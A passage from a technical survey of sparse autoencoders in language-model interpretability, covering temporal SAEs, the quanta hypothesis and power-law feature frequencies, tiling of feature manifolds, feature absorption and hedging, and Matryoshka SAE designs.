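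No model in the study had both Llama Scope and Gemma Scope dictionaries, so the difference could come from the models rather than the SAEs. Comparisons within one model suggest that the training recipe has some effect. On 627 matched tokens, BatchTopK latents had larger effects on later layers than Gemma Scope latents, which use JumpReLU. When only the activation function differed, JumpReLU latents had larger effects on the token's rank than TopK latents. The activation function alone therefore doesn't explain the differences between families.

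### Designs that separate tokens from context

A lookup table removes token identity but doesn't encourage latents to represent anything in particular. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) note that the topic of a passage usually stays the same from one token to the next, while grammar and word choice change. So they assign 20% of the dictionary to high-level latents and the rest to low-level latents. The high-level latents are trained to reconstruct the activation as well as they can alone, and the low-level latents supply what remains.

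A further term in the loss encourages the high-level latents to behave similarly on adjacent tokens. If $z_t^{(i)}$ lists their activations on token $t$ of text $i$, and $s$ is cosine similarity, the main part of this term is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp s\big(z_t^{(i)},\,z_{t-1}^{(i)}\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp s\big(z_t^{(i)},\,z_{t-1}^{(j)}\big)}.$$

The numerator rewards similarity to the previous token in the same text. The denominator penalises similarity to tokens from the other texts in the batch, so the SAE cannot satisfy the term with latents that never change.

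Bhalla and colleagues trained temporal SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, then fitted classifiers to the latents. Temporal SAEs were much better than BatchTopK and another design with nested groups of latents at identifying the subject of an exam question and which question a token came from, and about as good at identifying parts of speech. Their reconstructions were slightly worse, explaining 75% of the variance for Gemma compared with 76% for BatchTopK.

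The balance between topic and grammar in a dictionary depends on the designer's choices. On Pythia-160M, making half of the latents high-level raised accuracy on question identity by 0.09 and lowered it on parts of speech by 0.08. Contrasting each token with a random earlier one, instead of the token just before it, had a similar effect. The same model and training text can therefore yield dictionaries that emphasize tokens more or less.

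Later work disputes whether temporal SAEs go far enough. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) objects that they still have to reconstruct every token's vector, weighting each position equally, so the loss still rewards surface detail. It proposes SAEs that work on longer chunks of text. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) questions the smoothness assumption, because latents for concepts often fire at scattered positions in a passage. It also describes a design that splits each activation into a part that earlier context predicts and a part that the current token adds. *Priors in time* traces the problem to standard SAEs' assumption that the concepts on one token are independent of those on the next.

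### Whether token identity belongs to the model or the text

The main reply to this view is that language models do represent token identity. A token's embedding is the first component of the residual stream, and information about the token persists through later layers. Dooms and Wilhelm compared GPT-2's vector at the last position of a 128-token prompt with every vector in a trained lookup table. The closest match identified the last token 98% of the time at layer 5 and 88% at layer 10. A latent for "told" can therefore accurately describe something in the model.

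Even so, the training text may determine which tokens get latents and how many they get. An SAE with 24,576 latents can't have a separate latent for each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, although the model has an embedding for each one. Tokens are also a mild case of Heimersheim's problem, because the model certainly represents them, while it is much less certain to have a feature for Wikipedia's neutral style.

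Training SAEs on transformers with random weights is one way to separate the influence of the text from that of what the model has learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports such an experiment. According to *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), many of the resulting latents were about as interpretable as those from trained models, but they tended to respond to single tokens. A random model has learned nothing from text, so token frequencies and the model's basic design are enough to produce such single-token latents.

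The second study also compared SAEs trained on Pythia-70M with SAEs trained on a randomised copy of the model. The two sets of SAEs had few latents in common, even at the same layer, whereas SAEs trained independently on the original model were more alike. Text statistics alone therefore can't explain the whole dictionary of a trained model.

Researchers can retrain the SAE on different text, or they can remove a set of directions from the activations and then retrain it, as *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* does with the directions of latents that fire very often.

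Heimersheim proposes a test that doesn't rely on a dataset. A researcher receives five real latents and five invented ones with similar properties, and has to identify the real ones using only the model's weights and at most one prompt. If the model uses the real latents' directions, its weights should act on them differently than on arbitrary directions.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) includes measurements that could serve this purpose. It compares a latent's detecting direction with each token's embedding, and its writing direction with the weights that score the next token. It also calculates how the writing direction changes attention in the next layer, both which positions a given position attends to and how strongly later positions attend to it. A latent can have a precise role in attention without matching any token.

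A match between a latent and an embedding would be weak evidence on its own, because latents from a random model can match embeddings too. Attention weights are more informative, since they have no systematic relation to a token's direction until training creates one.

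## Whether feature frequencies follow a power law that leaves room for rare concepts

A sparse autoencoder can use extra latents to add concepts in order of frequency or to subdivide common ones. Training favours whichever lowers the loss more, which depends on how steeply concept frequencies fall and how quickly the benefit shrinks as a single concept gets more latents. If both follow power laws, comparing their exponents is enough to tell whether a growing dictionary mostly adds concepts or mostly subdivides them. The theory behind this comparison began as an explanation of why language models improve with size.

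### The quanta hypothesis

A language model's average loss falls smoothly as the model grows, roughly as a power of the number of parameters, but particular abilities often appear suddenly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose an explanation for both in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*: a model learns discrete units of knowledge or skill, called quanta, such as a fact or the ability to continue a sequence of numbers. In their account, the loss looks smooth because it averages over many small jumps.

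The hypothesis has three parts. A model has either learned a given quantum or it hasn't, and its loss depends only on which ones it has learned. Well-trained models learn the most useful quanta first. And the share of predictions that use the $k$-th quantum follows a power law:

$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(1+\alpha)}}{\zeta(1+\alpha)}.$$

The constant $\zeta(1+\alpha)$ makes the shares add up to 1. Here $\alpha$ is the amount by which the slope exceeds 1, whereas Liu and colleagues use $\alpha$ for the whole slope. Frequencies that fall as $i^{-1.5}$ have $\alpha = 0.5$ in this notation, and Zipf's law has $\alpha = 0$.

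Suppose each prediction depends on one quantum, and learning that quantum lowers the loss on those predictions from $b$ to $a$. A model that has learned the first $n$ quanta then has an average loss of

$$L_n = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k \;\approx\; a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(1+\alpha)}\,n^{-\alpha}.$$

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, $n$ is proportional to the model's size, and the reducible loss scales as that size to the power $-\alpha$. Training data can limit $n$ too. If a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn a quantum, $D$ examples let it learn a number of quanta proportional to $D^{1/(1+\alpha)}$. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) combines the two limits into one scaling law, in which the benefit of a larger model depends on how much distinct text is available.

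### Evidence for quanta

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial data built to satisfy it. Each input specified one of 500 subtasks and included 100 bits. The correct answer was whether three of those bits, chosen separately for each subtask, contained an odd or even number of 1s. Subtask frequencies followed the power law with $\alpha = 0.4$. Small networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. They learned each one abruptly, but the average loss fell smoothly.

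The exponents matched less well. In theory, the loss should have fallen as the number of training steps to the power $-0.29$, but the measured exponent was about $-0.45$, because rare subtasks took fewer steps to learn than expected.

Language models support the hypothesis less strongly. For six Pythia models of increasing size, the loss fell with an exponent of 0.083, so a model with ten times the parameters had about 17% less loss. A seventh, larger model did not fit the trend. On some tokens the loss dropped at one particular model size, as it would if the prediction depended on a single quantum, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes. This fits the hypothesis if most predictions use several quanta, but Michaud and colleagues concede that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. They say that discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption.

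They also tried to measure how often a model uses each quantum. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly. For each token, they calculated the gradient, which is how the loss on that token changes with each of the model's parameters. Tokens with similar gradients presumably rely on the same part of the model, so they clustered the tokens by gradient. In one cluster, every token was the next number in a sequence.

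Between the 100th and 1,000th largest clusters, sizes fell with a slope of $-1.24$, while the loss exponent implies $-1.083$. Michaud and colleagues estimate an uncertainty of at least 0.2 and consider the two slopes roughly consistent. But an uncertainty of 0.2 is also consistent with any $\alpha$ from about 0.04 to 0.44. On the parity data, where the true slope was $-1.4$, their method gave about $-1.1$.

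Frequency alone may not determine the order of learning. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the hypothesis treats quanta as independent, although some skills may build on others, and that the clusters often don't correspond to interpretable skills. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work in which language models learn component tasks before the composite tasks that use them. The assumption of power-law frequencies also has support outside language. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that the frequencies of board positions in Connect Four and Pentago games follow a power law.

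### From quanta to latents

The same argument works for an SAE if latents take the place of parameters. Let $p_i$ be the frequency of the $i$-th most common concept and $n_i$ the number of latents that represent it. Let $L_i(n_i)$ be the average loss on each occurrence, including the sparsity penalty. The total loss for a dictionary of $N$ latents is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N.$$

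Dividing the loss this way assumes that each latent fires for only one concept, that it writes only in that concept's directions, and that different concepts have perpendicular directions. Combined latents, such as one for blue squares, violate the first assumption, and superposition makes the third only approximately true.

Suppose every concept is discrete, so one latent captures it fully and a second adds nothing. The best allocation of $N$ latents is then one for each of the $N$ most common concepts. Under the power law, the loss from the concepts left out is proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$, and the rarest concept with a latent has a frequency proportional to $N^{-(1+\alpha)}$. This is the purest form of the view that dictionaries add concepts in order of frequency.

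### Tiling

Some concepts take up more than one direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the activations for the days of the week lie around a loop, and those for colours lie on a curved surface. An SAE can tile such a multi-dimensional feature, or feature manifold, with many latents, each active on a small part of it. Adding latents makes these parts smaller, so for a common concept, extra latents can keep making the reconstruction more accurate long after the first.

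The theory assumes that the error on a concept with $n$ latents falls as $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta = 2$, doubling the number of latents removes three-quarters of the error, so almost none remains after a few doublings. If $\beta = 0.05$, each doubling removes only 3.4%, so most of the error remains even with a hundred latents.

*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) solves this kind of allocation problem for neural networks in general. In its theory, data fall into clusters of inputs that require the same behaviour, and a network divides its capacity among the clusters. Percolation theory, the mathematics of how randomly linked points join up, predicts cluster sizes proportional to $1/k^2$ for data with many dimensions, so $\alpha = 1$. The more dimensions a cluster has, the more slowly extra capacity reduces the error on it.

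A team of interpretability researchers has since applied Brill's allocation model to SAEs. At the best allocation, moving a latent from one concept to another can't lower the loss, so an extra latent must be worth the same everywhere. An extra latent for concept $i$ lowers the loss by an amount proportional to $p_i\,n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$. Making this equal for all concepts gives

$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}.$$

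Common concepts get the most latents. Beyond some rank, the formula assigns a concept less than one latent, so it gets none. The effect of growing the dictionary depends on whether $\gamma$ is above or below 1.

In the coverage regime, $\alpha$ is smaller than $\beta$, so $\gamma$ is below 1 and the sum of $i^{-\gamma}$ keeps growing as the list of concepts lengthens. Latents spread out along the list, and the number of concepts with a latent grows in proportion to $N$.

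**Tiling regime.** If $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, then $\gamma$ is above 1 and the sum approaches a limit. The most common concepts keep a fixed share of the latents however large the dictionary gets. The number of concepts with a latent grows only as

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

If $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the exponent is $1.05/1.5 = 0.7$, so ten times as many latents cover about five times as many concepts, and a hundred times as many cover about 25 times as many. In a large dictionary, about a third of the latents go to the single most common concept. In the team's simulation of a dictionary with 100 million latents, only 3 million concepts had a latent, so at least 97 million latents subdivided concepts the dictionary already covered.

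The loss would not show this problem. In the tiling regime, finer tiles still improve the reconstruction, so the loss keeps falling as a power of dictionary size, $N^{-\beta}$.

### Whether tiling stops

The tiling regime requires concepts for which the loss keeps falling as the SAE uses more latents to represent them. To see whether such concepts exist, the team trained SAEs on one artificial feature at a time. When the points lay on the surface of a high-dimensional sphere, SAEs with an L1 penalty could use at least 10,000 latents before the loss levelled off. For spheres of six to eight dimensions, $\beta$ was roughly 0.05.

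Points on the surface of a sphere all have the same intensity. When the points varied in intensity as well as direction, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension. The SAEs appeared to have learned a set of axes instead of tiling the feature, with one latent for each axis's positive direction and one for its negative direction, because a latent can't be negative. The loss for SAEs with JumpReLU levelled off at the same number of latents.

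A plausible reason is that a latent's threshold applies to a value that combines intensity and direction. A point of intensity 2 that lies 60 degrees from a latent's detecting direction gives the same value as a point of intensity 1 exactly along it. When intensity varies, no single threshold can confine the latent to a small patch of directions. Features in real networks vary in intensity, and the team considers this probably the strongest argument against the tiling regime. If a ten-dimensional feature uses only 20 latents, a dictionary of millions has plenty left for other concepts.

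SAEs trained on a real language model spread a manifold across more latents than it has dimensions. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained SAEs of five designs on Llama 3.1 8B. They reconstructed known manifolds by adding latents one at a time, choosing the one that helped most at each step. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions that the manifold occupies. For calendar years, some latents fired on years ending in a particular digit, while others carried information about the decade. Different latents responded to different days of the week.

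These results show that SAEs tile real features, but they don't establish the tiling regime. A concept that uses 50 latents takes up little of a large dictionary unless that number keeps rising as the dictionary grows. Bhalla and colleagues used dictionaries of only two sizes, with about 33,000 and 66,000 latents, and averaged this result across designs. Sparsity also matters. On artificial data with 48 known manifolds, their SAEs came closest to a compact solution when about four latents were active per input. With more active latents, many redundant ones fired at once.

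Tiling would also make writing directions crowd together, because neighbouring tiles lie close to each other. The team that adapted Brill's model found little crowding in Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. Some dictionaries had 10 to 100 latents with a neighbour at a cosine similarity above 0.97, but in the one the team examined closely, all of those neighbours were dead. The lack of crowding is weak evidence against tiling, because Bhalla and colleagues found that the similarity of writing directions poorly identified which latents belonged to the same manifold, while patterns of firing together did much better.

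### Estimating the exponent from firing frequencies

Whether a dictionary is in the tiling regime also depends on $\alpha$, and estimating $\alpha$ requires knowing how often the model's features occur. The closest available measurement is how often latents fire. The team sorted the latents of two Gemma Scope dictionaries by firing frequency and measured the slope between the 100th and the 10,000th latent. The slope was $-0.74$ for the dictionary with about 16,000 latents and $-0.57$ for the one with about 32,000. The team interprets these slopes as an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7, assuming that each latent corresponds to one feature.

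This reading conflicts with the team's own formula. Frequencies proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ have a slope of $-(1+\alpha)$, so a slope of $-0.57$ means $\alpha = -0.43$, and $-0.74$ means $\alpha = -0.26$. An $\alpha$ of 0.5 to 0.7 would need slopes of $-1.5$ to $-1.7$. This is an easy mistake because some papers write the exponent as $-\alpha$ and others as $-(1+\alpha)$. For example, the $\alpha$ of 0.5 in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's test bed is $\alpha = -0.5$ in the notation used here.

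The correction reverses the conclusion. With $\alpha$ at 0.5 and $\beta$ at 0.05, the Gemma dictionaries would be well within the tiling regime. A negative $\alpha$ is smaller than any positive $\beta$, so it would put them in the coverage regime, where extra latents mostly go to new concepts.

However, a slope this shallow probably doesn't extend to rarer concepts. If a million concepts followed a slope of $-0.57$, the 32,768 most common would account for only about 23% of all occurrences. The total would grow without bound as more concepts were added, so the curve must steepen somewhere. The rare concepts missing from the dictionary matter most for this question.

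Firing frequencies can also misstate feature frequencies in several ways:

- Ten latents that tile one feature may each fire on only a tenth of its occurrences.
- A combined latent for blue squares fires less often than either blue things or squares occur.
- Absorption stops a general latent from firing on some of the occurrences of its concept.
- A latent that also fires on unrelated text looks more frequent than the feature it represents.

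The two Gemma slopes differ even though they cover the same ranks. If both dictionaries simply revealed the frequencies of the same set of features, the slopes should agree.

Tiling could hide a steep $\alpha$, but equal tiles would make most of the curve of firing frequency against rank nearly flat. If a concept's $n_i$ latents share its occurrences equally and fire one at a time, each has a firing frequency of $p_i/n_i$, which is proportional to $p_i^{\beta/(1+\beta)}$. With $\beta = 0.05$, the latents of one concept would fire only about twice as often as those of a concept a million times rarer. In the Gemma dictionaries, firing frequency falls about 14-fold and 30-fold between ranks 100 and 10,000, so most of these latents can't be equal tiles of a few common concepts. Unequal or overlapping tiles, like those for years, could produce a steeper curve.

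*Visual Words Meet BM25* (2026) reports much steeper slopes for SAE latents on seven image collections, from $-1.20$ to $-2.32$, or an $\alpha$ of 0.2 to 1.32. But it measures frequency as the share of images in which a latent fires, not the share of tokens, and it fits a line to all the active latents, including the rarest.

Another way to estimate $\alpha$ is from how language models scale. If the features that SAEs find are quanta, $\alpha$ should equal the exponent with which a model's loss falls as it grows. Published values of this exponent range from about 0.07 to 0.34. But in Liu and colleagues' experiments with strong superposition, the loss stayed close to a power law whatever the feature frequencies, so $\alpha$ can't necessarily be inferred from the exponent. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* also cautions that matching exponents don't identify the mechanism behind them.

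### Testing the exponents on Claude's dictionaries

The threshold frequencies from the completeness study on Claude 3 Sonnet allow a test that doesn't depend on firing frequencies. With one latent per concept, the threshold should fall as $N^{-(1+\alpha)}$, where $N$ is the number of alive latents, which grew from roughly 1 million to 12 million. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, the threshold should have fallen $12^{1.5}$-fold, or about 42-fold. Judging by the curves, it fell about 12-fold. The outer two of Templeton and colleagues' rescaled curves nearly coincide, whereas an $\alpha$ of 0.5 would have left them about 3.5 times apart.

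Under heavy tiling, the number of concepts with a latent instead grows as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$, and the rarest of them has a frequency proportional to that number raised to the power $-(1+\alpha)$. The factors of $1+\alpha$ cancel, so this threshold frequency falls as $N^{-(1+\beta)}$. The table gives the predictions for a 12-fold increase in alive latents.

| Assumption | Increase in concepts covered | Fall in threshold |
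|---|---|---|
| One latent per concept, $\alpha = -0.43$ (Gemma slope of $-0.57$) | 12-fold | 4-fold |
| One latent per concept, $\alpha = -0.26$ (Gemma slope of $-0.74$) | 12-fold | 6-fold |
| One latent per concept, $\alpha = 0$ (Zipf's law) | 12-fold | 12-fold |
| One latent per concept, $\alpha = 0.083$ (Pythia's loss exponent) | 12-fold | 15-fold |
| One latent per concept, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 12-fold | 42-fold |
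| Heavy tiling, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$ | 6-fold | 14-fold |

For positive exponents, the threshold falls as $N^{-(1+\min(\alpha,\beta))}$. Claude's curves imply that the smaller exponent is close to zero, though a twofold mismatch between the curves would allow a value of up to about 0.3. The curves are evidence against a steep frequency distribution with one latent per concept. But they are consistent with both Zipf's law without tiling and a steeper law with heavy tiling, even though one implies twice as large an increase in concepts as the other.

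Counting the latents for each common concept would distinguish heavy tiling from no tiling. A discrete concept has one latent in a dictionary of any size if there is no tiling, whereas heavy tiling makes the number of latents for a common concept grow in proportion to the dictionary. Claude's San Francisco latents did grow this way, but some of them may stand for separate, narrower concepts that are common enough to have their own latents.

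The level of the threshold is harder to reconcile with heavy tiling. With an L0 of 200, equal tiles would fire about 200 times as often as a concept at the threshold, so the concept's first latent would have to remove about 200 times as much error per firing as one more tile for the SAE to gain equally from both. This is possible if the first latent removes most of the error. With $\beta = 0.05$, one more tile removes at most 5% of the error that a single latent leaves, so a first latent that removed ten times as much error as it left would be enough. Counting the latents for a few hundred common concepts, in dictionaries of several sizes, would measure the amount of tiling without assuming anything about $\alpha$.

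## How specific latents absorb general concepts

A latent for a common concept may fire much less often than the concept occurs. Tiling is one possible reason, and feature absorption is another. In feature absorption, the latent for a general concept fails to fire on certain examples of it, and the latents for those specific examples add the general concept's direction to the reconstruction instead. The theory predicts that a general latent will miss common examples before rare ones.

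### A latent for words that start with S

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied absorption through spelling, because a word's first letter is easy to check. They showed Gemma 2 2B a few examples of words with their first letters, such as "tartan" and T, then asked it for the first letter of a new word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns one direction in activation space, on the residual-stream vector at the new word. They used 80% of the words for training and the rest for testing.

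For each letter, they then picked the latent whose detecting direction was closest to the probe's. They did this for the Gemma Scope dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. These latents did not match the probes' average F1 in any dictionary. They tended to have high precision and low recall where L0 was low, and low precision and high recall where it was high.

In a layer 3 dictionary with an L0 of 59, one latent detected words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. In one prompt it fired on every S word except "short", where a latent for variants of "short" fired instead. The "short" latent's decoder direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main S latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction.

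To test whether the model used this contribution, the researchers set latents to zero one at a time and measured how far the score for the correct letter fell relative to the average score for the other letters. Zeroing the "short" latent had a far larger effect than zeroing any other. The effect was no longer significant when they removed the S direction from that latent's writing direction before zeroing it. The model was therefore getting the first letter of "short" from the latent for the word.

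### Measuring the absorption rate

A latent for a letter can miss words because of ordinary feature splitting rather than absorption. One dictionary had separate latents for words starting with a capital L and a lowercase l, which together still cover the letter. Chanin and colleagues therefore begin with the group of latents that best identifies a letter, adding another latent as long as it raises F1 by more than 0.03. They then look for words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of these latents fire.

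Such a word counts as absorbed if one latent clearly supplies the letter. Removing that latent must lower the score by at least 1.0 more than removing any other latent, and its direction must have a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe classifies correctly.

The absorption rate was higher in larger dictionaries and in those with lower L0. It varied widely between letters, with no obvious pattern across layers. The researchers also found absorption in SAEs they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, including both L1 and TopK designs.

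*A is for Absorption* describes its measure of absorption as an underestimate. The measure misses cases in which several latents share the absorbed direction, or in which the general latent still fires, but weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because attention has moved the spelling information to another token position. The measure counts each word in the vocabulary once, so the rate is a poor guide to how often absorption occurs in running text.

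### Why training rewards absorption

Suppose a general concept has direction $g$ and a specific one has direction $s$. Both directions have length 1, they are perpendicular, and $s$ is present only when $g$ is. The number $\delta$ sets the degree of absorption, from 0 for none to 1 for complete:

| Latent | Detecting direction | Writing direction |
|---|---|---|
| General | $g - \delta s$ | $g$ |
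| Specific | $s$ | $s + \delta g$ |

When only the general concept is present, the general latent has value 1 and the specific latent has value 0, so the output is $g$. When both are present, the general latent has value $1-\delta$ and the specific latent has value 1. The output is then

$$(1-\delta)\,g + (s + \delta g) = g + s,$$

which is exactly right for any $\delta$. Absorption adds no reconstruction error.

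It does reduce activation. If the general concept has frequency $p_g$ and the specific one $p_s$, the two latents' average total activation is

$$(p_g - p_s) + p_s(2-\delta) = p_g + p_s(1-\delta).$$

Complete absorption therefore lowers it by $p_s$, and lowers L0 by the same amount because the general latent stays off whenever the specific concept is present. The saving depends on the specific concept's frequency, not the general one's.

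This proof, from Chanin and colleagues, leaves out the length of the writing directions. If the penalty includes length, complete absorption saves about 0.59 per occurrence instead of 1, as with the combined latent for blue squares. The saving is still proportional to $p_s$. Under TopK, absorption instead frees one of the $k$ places for a latent that can reduce the error elsewhere.

In a test with four artificial features and four latents, the SAE recovered all four features when they occurred independently. The researchers then made one feature, present on 5% of inputs, occur only alongside another present on 25%. The more common feature's latent stopped firing whenever the rarer feature was present, while the latents for the other two features were unaffected.

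Absorption was only partial under less regular conditions. When the strength of the general feature varied, its latent still fired on some inputs containing both features, but with an activation of about 0.2 instead of 1. When the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general latent had an activation of 0.67 on inputs containing both.

### Which words a general latent should lose first

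A specific concept can absorb a general one only if the specific concept has its own latent. If the $1/N$ threshold from Claude's dictionaries also applied to Gemma's, words that occur more than 61 times per million tokens would probably have their own latents in a dictionary of 16,384 latents. In a dictionary of 65,536, the threshold would be 15 times per million. The table applies these thresholds to four words that start with S, using invented frequencies.

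| Word | Occurrences per million tokens | Latent likely with 16,384? | Latent likely with 65,536? | Fall in L0 if absorption is complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| said | 2,000 | Yes | Yes | 0.002 |
| short | 200 | Yes | Yes | 0.0002 |
| sleeve | 30 | No | Yes | 0.00003 |
| sloth | 1 | No | No | No latent to absorb it |

The training incentive for absorption is ten times as strong for "said" as for "short", so the S latent should stop firing on "said" first. In the idealised case, absorption has no downside, so with enough training the S latent would stop firing on every word that has its own latent. But real directions overlap, so subtracting the direction of "sleeve" from the S latent's detecting direction could weaken its response to similar words. For a rare word, this harm could outweigh the benefit of absorption.

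The same reasoning would explain why larger dictionaries have more absorption. The larger dictionary in the table has a latent for "sleeve", so the S latent can stop firing on that word too. Chanin and colleagues report results by letter but not by word frequency, so they didn't test whether absorption affects common words first.

Absorption can change what a general latent appears to represent. If words with their own latents make up 60% of all occurrences of S words, complete absorption leaves the S latent firing on the other 40%, mostly rarer words. If every S word had its own latent, the S latent would never fire. In the Gemini dictionary, the latent for words beginning with "a" similarly fired on only some of those words.

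### Concepts too rare for a latent of their own

"Sloth" has the opposite problem. The S latent still fires on it because no narrower latent has replaced it, but the dictionary has no latent specific to sloths. Latents for animals, slowness and South American wildlife may together reconstruct part of the meaning, and the rest stays in the reconstruction error.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for a different outcome, in which one general latent replaces several specific ones. In their model, each specific concept's direction is the general direction plus a perpendicular part of length $\alpha$. If $k$ of these concepts are present and each active latent costs $\lambda$, separate latents cost $k\lambda$. A single general latent costs $\lambda$ and leaves an error of $\alpha^2 k$, so it is at least as cheap when

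$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and two concepts present, $\lambda$ must be at least 0.5 for the general latent to give a lower loss. With only one concept present, it never does. A token usually belongs to only one word, so this effect is unlikely to explain why "sloth" has no latent. It could matter more for topics that occur together. The comparison also assumes that the dictionary has room for every specific latent, but a concept as rare as "sloth" may lack one because the dictionary is too small.

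### Hedging in dictionaries that are too small

A concept without its own latent can still affect the latents of other concepts. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that an SAE with too few latents mixes correlated features, which they call hedging.

Suppose there is one latent for a general concept, and a specific concept is present on a fifth of its occurrences. If the latent writes $g + t s$ at full strength each time, the average squared error is

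$$0.8\,t^2 + 0.2\,(1-t)^2.$$

Writing only the general direction ($t=0$) gives an error of 0.2. The lowest error, 0.16, occurs at $t = 0.2$, which is the specific concept's share of the general concept's occurrences. The trained SAE mixed in slightly more, about a quarter, because its latent could also fire more strongly when both concepts were present. If the specific concept accounted for only one occurrence in a thousand, the best $t$ would be 0.001. A missing concept that is rare within its family therefore contributes almost nothing to the general latent's direction.

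A latent can mix two concepts even when neither implies the other. When two features tended not to occur together, the latent for one included a negative amount of the other. When they were independent, the latent contained only its own feature, and the decoder's fixed offset included the missing feature's average.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Which concepts have latents | Both | Only one |
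| What training gains | Fewer or weaker activations | Lower reconstruction error |
| Relation between the concepts | The specific one implies the general one | Any correlation, positive or negative |
| Effect of a larger dictionary | More absorption | Less hedging |

To measure hedging in language models, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it. If the old latents had included parts of features that lacked their own latents, their decoder directions should lose some of their components along the new latents' directions. The researchers compared this change with the change in an SAE trained for just as long without the extra latents, and subtracted the overlap expected by chance. In Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much greater in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536, the largest size they tested.

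One added latent responded to CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages. The old latent that this addition changed most was for "rel", an HTML attribute that web pages often use to link to CSS files. Before CSS had its own latent, the "rel" latent had apparently contained part of the CSS direction.

### The wrong number of active latents

Latents can also mix features when the dictionary is large enough but L0 is wrong. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) generated data from 50 correlated features, with an average of 11 present at a time. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered all 50. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed several features. With an L0 of 18, some latents mixed features, but many were still correct.

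At an L0 of 5, the mixed dictionary had a squared error of 2.73, whereas a dictionary of the true features had an error of 4.88, so training favours the mixed dictionary. Raising L0 to 11 later in training didn't fully repair the latents, but starting with L0 too high and then lowering it did repair them.

The latents for the most frequent features were particularly badly affected when L0, the number of latents active on each input, was too low. Too low an L0 can therefore damage common concepts even though they have latents, whereas a dictionary with too few latents should miss the rarest concepts.

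The right L0 for a language model SAE is uncertain. In SAEs with 32,768 latents for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, small groups of latents worked best as classifiers at an L0 of around 200. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. But single latents in Gemma Scope classified first letters best, by average F1, at an L0 of about 25–50 in the earlier half of the model and 50–100 in the later half. Latents for rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0. A single L0 may therefore be too low for some concepts and too high for others.

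### Matryoshka SAEs

A Matryoshka SAE contains several dictionaries, one inside another. *Feature Hedging* describes one for Gemma 2 2B in which the first 128 latents form the smallest dictionary, the first 512 the next, and so on up to 32,768. Each has to reconstruct the activation without the latents outside it:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \beta_m\,\|x-\hat{x}_m\|_2^2.$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. The standard version sets every weight $\beta_m$ to 1.

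Suppose the S latent is in the smallest dictionary and the "short" latent is only in a larger one. If the S latent stops firing on "short", the smallest dictionary loses the S direction there and its error rises, which discourages absorption during training. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows this on artificial features, where the nested SAE recovered the general features that an ordinary SAE absorbed. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that Matryoshka SAEs also had much less absorption and splitting than other designs in a set of standard tests on Gemma 2 2B.

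Matryoshka SAEs have more hedging, however, because their inner dictionaries are small. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso note that hedging adds specific directions to a general latent's detecting direction, while absorption subtracts them, so the two effects can cancel out. In an artificial example, the two nearly cancelled when the inner dictionary had a weight of 0.25. For Gemma, the researchers gave each dictionary about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. This improved several scores over both the standard Matryoshka SAE and an ordinary SAE, but they don't expect one set of weights to suit every concept.

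### A penalty for inconsistent latents

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, keep a single dictionary and add a penalty that compares latents across a batch of tokens. For each latent $i$, they find the latent $j(i)$ with the most similar writing direction. If $\rho_i$ is the cosine similarity of the two directions, or zero if that is negative, and $Z_i$ lists latent $i$'s activations across the batch, the penalty is

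$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\rho_i^2\,\big(\|Z_i\|_2+\|Z_{j(i)}\|_2\big).$$

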